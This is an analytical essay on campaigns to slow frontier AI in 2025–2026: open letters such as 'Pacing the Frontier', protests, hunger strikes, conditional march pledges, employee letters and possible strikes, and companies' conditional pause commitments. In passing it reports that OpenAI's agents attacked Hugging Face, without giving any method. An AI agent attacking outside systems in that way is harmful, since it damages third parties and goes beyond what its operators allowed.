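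Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed *Pacing the Frontier* but thought it was "softpedaling". He worries that readers who see "security measures" and "oversight" in it may decide that ordinary methods can handle the problem, and he considers those methods useless against AI that improves itself. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. If Soares is right, a politician could meet the small request, think the problem was under control, and be harder to persuade next time.

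Mowshowitz agreed with much of the criticism but defended the wording. He thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signers and that the text was about the best available balance between how much to say and how many people would sign. His own complaint is that the largest request came first. In 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter but was glad of it, a reaction he now calls a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed, and that for years opponents have used it "as a club" against people who express much milder concerns.

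The timing only partly supports his claim. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still signed the extinction statement ten weeks after the pause letter, and the letter may have helped by making a one-sentence statement that demanded nothing look moderate. The damage he describes came later, in arguments with people who had heard of the pause and took every warning as another call for one. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter.

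The most powerful signers of the 2023 extinction statement, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, did not sign the superintelligence statement, which made a larger request more than two years later. Mowshowitz thought many people had become less concerned about the risk in the meantime and suggested asking the original signers to reaffirm the extinction statement.

Ball's record is more encouraging for those who want to start small. In the 2025 debate he said he would have been open, depending on the details, to a statement calling for investigation or for guarantees companies could make about testing their models. By July 2026 he was working at OpenAI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. This was roughly the kind of request he had said he could accept. But he had also changed employers, and the attack on Hugging Face had just happened.

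Larger requests followed within weeks. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The request required no sacrifice from the lawmakers themselves. The same month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This went well beyond asking the government for tools. Signing may have made it easier for him to say, but he had also watched OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face and seen the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, make large gains in science and coding.

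## Protests and pledges to march if enough others do

Joining a protest is harder for an AI employee than signing a letter, which she can do from her desk. She has to give up part of a day, perhaps travel, and stand in the street where a colleague or photographer may recognise her. *You should come to the AI protest*, an online appeal for a San Francisco march in July 2026, calls attending brave because it carries some personal risk. It argues that if everyone stays home to protect their own standing, nobody will voice their private beliefs in public.

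In April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but joining its protests now carried a greater risk to a person's reputation.

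### How one crowd affects the next

A petition's total rarely falls, but each march is counted afresh, and newspapers report the new count. Suppose 1,000 people in a city sympathise with a campaign, and each expects the next march to be as big as the last. A hundred of them always come, 200 more come if they expect at least 150 people, and the other 700 come if they expect at least 280. If the last march drew 100 people, so will the next, and the campaign stalls. If a famous speaker raises the turnout to 200, the following march will draw 300 people and the one after that all 1,000. If a storm cuts the turnout at any of these marches to 50, the next will draw only 100.

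Whether a crowd raises or lowers expectations depends on what people expected before. A crowd of 300 would disappoint after one of 3,000, but it was good news for PauseAI in London in February 2026. PauseAI (2026) reported the turnout alongside a claim by its UK director, Joseph Miller, that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last".

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A hunger strike needs few people because its force comes from how much each of them gives up. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi on the third day (Dazed, 2025). Trazzi called the situation an emergency in his opening statement, which Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

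The strikers' demands differed. Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi and Sheremet wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi argued in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) that a pause could be coordinated worldwide once enough company heads had said this publicly. In that interview he asked only for a promise not to *release* more frontier models, which would let a company keep training them.

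Hassabis would have given up very little by agreeing, since he would have had to act only if everyone else did. One critic of the strike thought this made the request almost pointless. The critic argued that the other companies were unlikely to all agree unless the US government told them to, so the statement would only reveal DeepMind's position, and that the strikers would do better to press Hassabis to ask the government to stop everyone. But revealing positions was much of Trazzi's plan. If the companies are in an assurance problem, each one that says it would pause if the others did gives the others a reason to expect more companies to join.

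Neither company immediately replied to Business Insider. Trazzi stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet and Reichstadter carried on, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). The nearest thing to an answer came four months later, in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. He replied "I think so", as the writer Robert Wright recounts in a passage reprinted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), but he made no promise on DeepMind's behalf. Campaigners have quoted the remark ever since.

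### The marches of 2026

PauseAI has campaigned for a pause in frontier development since 2023. A smaller group, Stop AI, demands the closure of OpenAI and a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as people. In the summer of 2025, a PauseAI protest in London still drew only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

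The London march of February 2026 was much larger, partly because PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Marchers' concerns ranged from extinction to jobs and art. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. According to the event page, very few people favour the race, but everyone needs to coordinate to slow it. A broad coalition attracts more people, but they may not agree on what they are marching for. One attendee, writing in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI and considers worries about its water use "dumb".

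In San Francisco, Trazzi extended his demand of DeepMind to the whole industry. His group, Stop the AI Race, wanted the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. He led marches past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, and past those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported after the July march that the companies had not responded directly.

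Three days after that march, Hassabis proposed a standards body and, if it found major risks, a slowdown coordinated between the companies (Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). He had already said something similar at Davos, before either San Francisco march, so the march may not have prompted his proposal.

Trazzi's group began by asking companies to say what they would do if their rivals stopped, but by the end of the year it was asking governments to make them all stop. In September the marchers ended at City Hall, where they urged the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency, and they called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). By November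 the group wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

On 20 October activists walked out in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development (KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). PauseAI UK marched again in London in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

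| Date | Place | Attendance | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | a few dozen | Press (Transformer) |
| Saturday 28 February 2026 | London | about 300 at the peak | Press (Transformer); 500 over the whole day, according to Pull the Plug |
| A Saturday in March | San Francisco | nearly 200 | Organiser (Trazzi); "a few dozen" to "a couple hundred" in the press (Transformer) |
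| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | about 400 | Press (Financial Express) |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco | dozens | Press (Africanews) |
| Tuesday 20 October | San Francisco, one of 50 cities | about two dozen | Press (KQED) |
| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco | about 150 | Press (AFP in La Nación) |
| Saturday 14 November | Paris | about 100 | Organiser (Pause IA) |
| November | London | hundreds | Press (Yeni Şafak) |

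Press counts of the same crowd differ widely. For July, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gives the San Francisco Chronicle's lower figure, while *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports "hundreds". For September, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) puts the "dozens" at about two dozen. Even so, the San Francisco crowds clearly grew or held steady from March to July, shrank sharply in September and only partly recovered in November.

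The day of the week probably explains much of the drop in turnout. Both weekday protests in San Francisco drew about two dozen people, while the Saturday marches drew roughly 150 to 400. Alarm about AI was not lower in September. That month's march came five days after Amodei's essay calling for pacing, while he and Altman were in the city to speak at Dreamforce, a large technology conference. But someone who read only that two dozen people had turned up would expect fewer at the next march, even if the low turnout was due to the weekday.

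The November march drew fewer people than July's even though it was on a Saturday, perhaps because the group held gatherings in about 20 cities at once. A Berkeley student told AFP that the movement might sound like a whisper, but that there would be silence if people stopped (Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*).

### A march that happens only if 100,000 people pledge

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence* where people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only when 100,000 people have pledged, because they say large marches can be very powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". They will then try to give at least a month's notice,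 unless an emergency pushed the total past 100,000. If the pledges never reach that number, they will put their efforts into other strategies.

PauseAI's Washington group, by contrast, planned a march from the Capitol to the State Department to demand a treaty without waiting for a set number of people to commit. PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* lists seven people as having gone. This counts online registrations, so the actual crowd may have been larger.

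The pledge removes the risk of turning up alone. Suppose joining a march of 100,000 is worth 3 to someone, joining a tiny one is worth nothing, and the journey costs 1. Without a pledge, she should travel only if she thinks the chance of a huge crowd is above one in three. If she thinks the chance is 1%, she would lose 0.97 on average by travelling. If she pledges instead, she travels only if the target is reached, so at the same 1% she gains 0.02 on average. Pledging is worthwhile however pessimistic she is, as long as she would want to join the big march. Raemon, who designed the page, calls this a "conditional kickstarter", after the crowdfunding site whose backers pay only if a project meets its target (*Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*).

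A conditional pledge works only if pledgers keep their word. MIRI tells readers that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count", but the march goes ahead once 100,000 people have promised to come, however many then do. Raemon himself expects most ordinary signers to mean that they will make a good-faith effort to come. If half the pledgers came, the march would have 50,000 people, and the organisers would have needed 200,000 pledges to get 100,000.

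The assurance problem also returns once the organisers have set a date. Suppose 60,000 of the pledgers will come regardless, and the other 40,000 will come only if they expect at least 80,000 people. If each of those 40,000 expects the others in that group to stay at home, they all stay at home, and only 60,000 people march. A public list of booked trains and buses would then help more than a longer list of pledges. People who never pledged might also come once a big march was certain.

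The pledge count is public, so anyone can see how far it falls short of the target. It stood at 711 when Raemon appealed for more pledges. He wanted to pass 1,000, which he thought was the lowest number at which visitors might start to believe in the march. The latest count, on 31 May 2026, was 1,056, about 1% of the target, with 1,896 people signed up for notifications. Passing 1,000 had evidently not set off a rush of pledges by then.

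The organisers have set no deadline, and say that reaching the number could take months or years. The pledge therefore has no date on which it officially fails, but people are promising to be free on an unknown date. One commenter on Raemon's appeal said that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all days would be feasible.

Other readers wanted a lower number, such as 10,000. One pointed to Moscow in 2011, where by his account a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people showed others that it was safe to come, and the next was about twice as large. Raemon replied that the first of those rallies was already far larger than 10,000. He thought getting 10,000 people to march would take about as much work as getting 100,000, and would use up favours he wanted to ask of famous people only once. Another reader would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for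 one of 10,000. A third doubted that small protests do harm, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone at 15 and he would never have heard of it if it had failed.

A single number can't suit all of these people. The organisers could let each pledger name the smallest march they would join, and hold a march of a given size once that many pledgers had named that size or a smaller one. They would then be measuring F(x) in Granovetter's model, the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, which protest organisers normally have to guess.

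### Why so few of the people who agree turn up

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, recruited through web panels and weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. In that poll, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until a condition was met, a result similar to the 64% opposition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. The margin of sampling error for a sample that size is only about three points either way. The wording is a bigger worry, because campaigners published both polls and had an interest in the answer. For example, the later poll found that Americans choose "human control over speed" by 8 to 1, but that choice sets a comforting phrase against an unappealing one.

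In an older AI Policy Institute poll, from September 2023, 63% of respondents said regulators should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI cites the poll as proof that the group "exercises the will of the people". Preventing superintelligence comes close to a ban, but the question did not include closing OpenAI.

The three polls used different questions, so the small rise from 63% to 69% may not reflect a change in opinion. Protest attendance grew from dozens to hundreds, then fell back to dozens in San Francisco, so it evidently depends on much besides how many people agree.

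One explanation for the gap is that sympathisers are waiting for one another. The pledge is the best available test of this because it removes the main reason to wait. People who would gladly march with 100,000 others lose almost nothing by pledging, yet by the end of May the Statement on Superintelligence had more than 60 signatures for every pledge. The statement had far more publicity, and the pledge page opens by saying that everyone will die, which put off some readers who wanted to support it. But more people had signed up for notifications than had pledged, and fear of a small crowd can't explain why they didn't pledge. They may have disliked the lack of a fixed date, the travel or the book's certainty.

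The other explanation is that most people who tell a pollster they oppose superintelligence don't feel strongly enough to give up a day for it. Americans do march in large numbers over other issues. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) reports an estimated 9 million participants on 17 October at events of the No Kings movement, which opposes President Trump. The AI walkout took place three days later. It had experienced organisers, since its partners included Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. If each of the 50 cities had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the total would have been about 1,200.

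The comparison is somewhat unfair to the walkout because it fell on a Tuesday and Irreplaceable, the non-profit that organised it, had launched only in August, whereas No Kings had been growing since June 2025. A cascade could explain that growth, but so could rising anger at the president.

Among the general public, not caring much and not having heard of the marches explain the gap better than waiting for others to join does. A pollster could check this by asking people how large a march against superintelligence would have to be before they would join it. If most say they would not join a march of any size, campaigners need to make people care more, and a better pledge would achieve little.

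Waiting for others to march is more plausible among people who work in AI or hope to, because they have the most to lose by being seen. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by a speaker at the San Francisco protest in March, describes a crowd mostly of people who already thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone. In July, the Chronicle found AI professionals and students there as well. One who gave the newspaper her name was Aleesa Carbo, on a fellowship that trains researchers who often go on to companies like Anthropic.

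## Collective action by employees of AI companies

Researchers who don't want to be seen at a protest can act together at work, where their employers depend on them. Employees of frontier developers published four widely noticed open letters between November 2023 and July 2026. The boldest, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave, also drew by far the largest share of eligible signers.

### What sets an employee's threshold

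An employee's threshold depends partly on what she could lose. Suppose a company would dismiss at most 10 people over a critical letter because it could not spare more. If 20 people sign, each has a 50% chance of losing her job, and if 500 sign, each has a 2% chance. Someone who will accept a 5% risk therefore signs once there are 200 names. Losing the job matters less to someone who can easily find another, as a good AI researcher usually can. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer risk more, since they may have to leave the country.

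AI companies also pay employees in shares, which employees own only after staying for a set time. At Anthropic the wait is six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so someone who resigns in the fifth month gets no shares. But shares can also make it easier to leave. Boursorama's *Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November made most of the company's staff multimillionaires. Multimillionaires can afford to lose their jobs, but they may also own shares that would fall in value if the company slowed down.

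Loyalty also affects whether employees join, especially at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September 2026, said that its staff understood the dangers but believed that no rival would be as responsible. An employee who believes this may think that weakening her company makes the world less safe. She might not join even if half her colleagues did, because she is waiting for the staff of rival companies to join too.

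A manager's signature can lower all these thresholds at once, since a company is unlikely to punish people for agreeing with their boss.

### From a threat to leave to a right to warn

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, employees published a letter telling the board to resign and to reinstate him and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. They wrote that they might otherwise move to a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. About 500 people had signed when journalists first obtained the letter, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually did, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman. Within two days of the letter's publication, the board agreed to bring Altman back.

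Nearly every incentive favoured signing. Nobody risked unemployment, senior managers had signed, and the crisis threatened a planned sale in which employees could have sold their shares. Once 500 names were on the letter, people who had not signed stood out more than those who had. The rise from 500 to 700 looks like a cascade, though some people may have needed a few hours to hear about the letter and read it.

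*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had thirteen signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report dangers, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Signing was risky, and all four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

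A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen signatories, had refused. OpenAI dropped the practice before the letter appeared. No company seems to have accepted all four of the letter's requests. In 2025, California's SB 53 gave some employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic dangers.

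The third letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, came in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist pressure to loosen their limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

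Of the four letters, this one comes closest to the threshold model, because its signers wanted to change what people at each company expected the other to do. A Google engineer could learn from it that many OpenAI engineers opposed the deal, but the letter was weak because the decision was Altman's. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and critics disagreed about how far that met the signers' demand.

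| Letter | Demand | Risk to signers | Share of those eligible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | The board resigns and reinstates Altman, or signers may leave for Microsoft | Low, with a job waiting for everyone | Over 90% of OpenAI | Altman returned |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Freedom to report dangers | High for current staff | Well under 1% of OpenAI's and DeepMind's staff | OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism |
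| *We Will Not Be Divided*, early 2026 | Their own companies keep limits on military use | Moderate, since their leaders were negotiating the deal | Under 1% of Google and OpenAI | OpenAI made a deal, with limits that Altman described as similar |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | Low where leaders had signed | About 4% of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

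The percentages in the last row come from a count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz published. On the evening of the launch, Trask searched the list for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These figures are rough, because a word search can count a name twice and LinkedIn totals include sales staff and recruiters.

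Over 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the threat to resign over Altman's dismissal, but only 3.3% signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a mild request to the government, even though smaller requests usually attract more signers. The dismissal affected everyone's job and shares, and everyone knew about it within hours. By July 2026 the company was more than thirteen times as large, and many employees may never have heard of *Pacing the Frontier* before its launch.

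### The text and signers of *Pacing the Frontier*

The statement's signers note that the companies themselves believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society "may need the option to buy time". Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signers therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

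The signatories do not specify the tools. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026), experts say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Such a scheme would help in both an assurance problem and a prisoner's dilemma, so people could sign without deciding which one their employer faced. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

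Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the claim that nobody can slow down alone. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He is right that nothing prevents a company from stopping, but stopping alone would achieve little. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six, a rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead, so the leader has delayed the frontier by three months at most. Sinofsky's point is stronger against companies that refuse to give up even part of their lead, since the leader in this example could stop for two months and still be ahead.

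Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. Bloomberg reported that it circulated privately before publication. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the industry's best-known names signed. The organisers also had some say in how names appeared. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name but that the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler". The launch list's 867 named signers therefore include at least one whose real name does not appear.

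Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the 1,273 signers two days after the launch as "verified". Organisers can check an anonymous signer by sending a message to her company email account, which proves where she works without publishing her name. But she must trust the organisers to keep her identity secret, and her employer may be able to see the message.

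The 267 anonymous signers on launch day raised the total but did not make it much safer for others to sign openly. In the earlier example, a company that wants to dismiss ten people can choose only from the names it knows. If 100 people sign openly and 100 anonymously, each open signer still faces a 10% risk. Anonymous signatures do help an employee who is waiting because she is unsure about the cause, since she can see how many colleagues share her concern.

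The launch list began with the most senior signatories. Those from Anthropic included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, appear near the top of the September list but were not among the first twenty names the day after the launch. They may have waited to see who else would sign, or the organisers may have reached them late.

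### Whether the letter opposed the employers

Employee letters normally ask the employer to give something up, but *Pacing the Frontier* asked the employers for nothing, and two of them endorsed it on launch day. Anthropic pointed out that it had already called for tools to pace the frontier in research published the month before, so its employees were supporting a position the company had taken first.

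OpenAI's endorsement was more guarded. The company said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so fast that the world would need to pace it. Like the OpenAI statement quoted in the 2023 pause letter, this one included no test for recognising that point.

At Meta, by contrast, the chief AI scientist signed on the day that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies' talk of doom, as The Next Web reported. Meta engineers who signed were publicly disagreeing with the head of their company, while Anthropic engineers were agreeing with theirs, so a Meta signature is better evidence that someone would act against an employer's wishes. Anthropic had the highest share of signers of the three companies Trask measured. This fits the idea that employees sign more readily when their managers have signed, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI.

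Critics suspected that the leaders were using their staff to lobby for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web calls this an accusation, not a proven motive. The leaders' support also helped staff, because Pachocki and Amodei had signed a statement about losing control of AI that employees could cite when they asked for more.

On a slowdown, employees who signed the letter were acting with their employer at Anthropic and, more cautiously, at OpenAI. The letter showed that many employees wanted governments to make a slowdown possible, but it provided little evidence of how many would insist on one if their own company refused.

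### What signers did next, and Coxon's resignation

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began meeting to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which started as an informal project to press for stronger safeguards and help workers act together.

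Jacob Coxon, one of the launch-day signers, announced his resignation in a post on 8 September. He had spent about three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic only in May because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety job there, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Before leaving, he talked to Kokotajlo, who reportedly told him that quitting was the right decision. Talking to someone who has already resigned may lower a person's threshold for quitting more than a thousand signatures would, since it shows what life is like afterwards.

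He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he kept those he had earned at OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, he called his OpenAI stake "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him for it, he promised to donate the stake's full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later.

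After a researcher resigned from Anthropic, two colleagues who stayed publicly backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work and had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

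The reaction inside the companies is some of the best evidence from this period that people were waiting for one another. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic employees writing in a group chat that Coxon's post was "what we've all been saying" and that he "took the group chat public". Many of them had long agreed with him, so the post told them little new about the danger. Afterwards, according to six of the people interviewed, some staff began urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

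However, the meetings had started in July, after an accident that did change what people knew. The newspaper also relied on a dozen employees who were willing to talk to reporters, and they were probably more worried than their colleagues. Coxon's appeal to other researchers did not lead to a reported wave of resignations. His colleagues spoke up instead, which was a much smaller sacrifice than leaving. Amodei's essay calling for pacing came out four days after the resignation, but the timing does not show that Coxon prompted it.

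Coxon spent the autumn trying to persuade politicians. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI in October, and he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. By then he thought only political action would slow the companies down.

### Refusing to do the work

Employees who jointly refuse to work on a project might stop it, while a single resignation removes only one person. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI researchers could win such a dispute more easily than workers at Starbucks, because there are so few of them. A company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, similarly report that a few elite researchers were challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies, and that any deal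 between the companies or with the government would have to satisfy them.

Delaying a training run may therefore require only a tiny share of a company's staff to refuse to work on it. Suppose OpenAI's next run needs 200 specialists and would slip if 30 of them stopped work. Thirty people are 0.3% of the roughly 10,500 employees that Trask counted, and more than ten times as many had signed the letter. The effect would depend on which employees refused. At least five OpenAI employees on the *Pacing the Frontier* launch list gave pre-training as their job, including the lead of its pre-training systems. Nobody knows whether they would stop work, and signing a request to the government does not suggest that they would.

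American law gives strikers some protection. According to Astral Codex Ten, two workers acting together are enough to qualify, and a company may not fire people for striking over working conditions. AI that builds better AI could count as a working condition, because it would replace the researchers. But the law does not protect supervisors, who probably include some of the most influential researchers. The blog argues that these people are too valuable for the companies to dismiss anyway.

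Companies could still replace some of the employees who refuse by moving staff from other projects or hiring from rivals with very large offers. The people most likely to refuse are also those most worried about safety, so a refusal that failed to stop a training run might leave it to less careful colleagues. Coxon's departure similarly made it harder to organise from inside. He was close to what Granovetter calls an instigator, and a joint refusal is less likely at a company with fewer instigators.

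The larger difficulty is that a refusal at one company would mostly help its rivals. OpenAI's staff could threaten to go to Microsoft in November 2023 because they wanted to continue the same work. People who want the work to slow down gain nothing by moving, and their threat succeeds only if staff at the other developers refuse too. If the specialists at each company independently had a 50% chance of reaching the number needed, the chance that all five would do so is about 3%. If only OpenAI and Anthropic mattered, it would be 25%.

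Astral Codex Ten proposes that employee groups at different companies agree to strike together. If OpenAI's managers ordered a design that was harder to monitor and claimed that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's whether they would also refuse. Agreements between unions also attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, so staff might be able to arrange a slowdown that their executives wanted but were afraid to discuss. This protection covers disputes about pay and working conditions, but it might not cover a deal made mainly to slow down a product.

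As of December 2026, no group of employees appears to have stopped work to slow frontier AI. The closest precedent is from 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles restricting military uses of AI, according to TechRadar. Bloomberg reported at the time that a group of engineers had also refused to build a security feature needed for sensitive military contracts, and that the company postponed it. Those employees changed what Google did, but other contractors continued Project Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

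A conditional pledge could reduce the risk of refusing alone, as the march pledge does for protesters. Researchers would promise a trusted outsider that they would stop work on a named kind of training run once, for example, 50 specialists at each of the leading developers had made the same promise. No signer would be exposed until that number was reached. The outsider would need to be able to tell who was a specialist, and the signers would have to keep their word when their managers offered them more money to stay.

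Nolan reports that in June Anthropic published research showing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. If AI takes over more of the work of building AI, companies will need fewer researchers, and a refusal by those researchers to work will have less effect.

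## Companies that say they would slow down if rivals did

A chief executive can postpone a training run alone, while employees have to refuse together to delay one. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind had all described how they might change their plans depending on what rivals did. Some of these statements were company policy, and others were brief remarks in interviews.

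### What a usable promise contains

"We will slow down if others do" is a conditional commitment, but a rival could not act on it. Suppose the rival delays a training run by two weeks. It can't tell whether two weeks is enough, whether a third company has to join, or whether the promise will still hold next month. Before relying on the promise, it would need to know five things:

- who must act
- what they must do, and what the company will do in return
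- how anyone will check
- who decides whether the condition holds
- how long the arrangement lasts

A company could state the terms of a conditional pause in two sentences. It might promise to start no training run above 10^27 operations for six months, beginning on the day four named rivals published the same promise. An auditor acceptable to all five companies would inspect their data centres and announce the start date. None of the conditional statements companies made before September 2026 named the rivals they depended on.

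### OpenAI's two clauses

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

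In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that was both ahead and careful and to help it instead, whether or not anyone slowed down. With two companies, this would have ended the race, but with five, three would still have been competing with the combined project. OpenAI would also have had to judge the rival's values and prospects, and it had strong commercial reasons to find fault with both. The charter described being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" as necessary for OpenAI to be effective, which gave the company another reason to keep competing.

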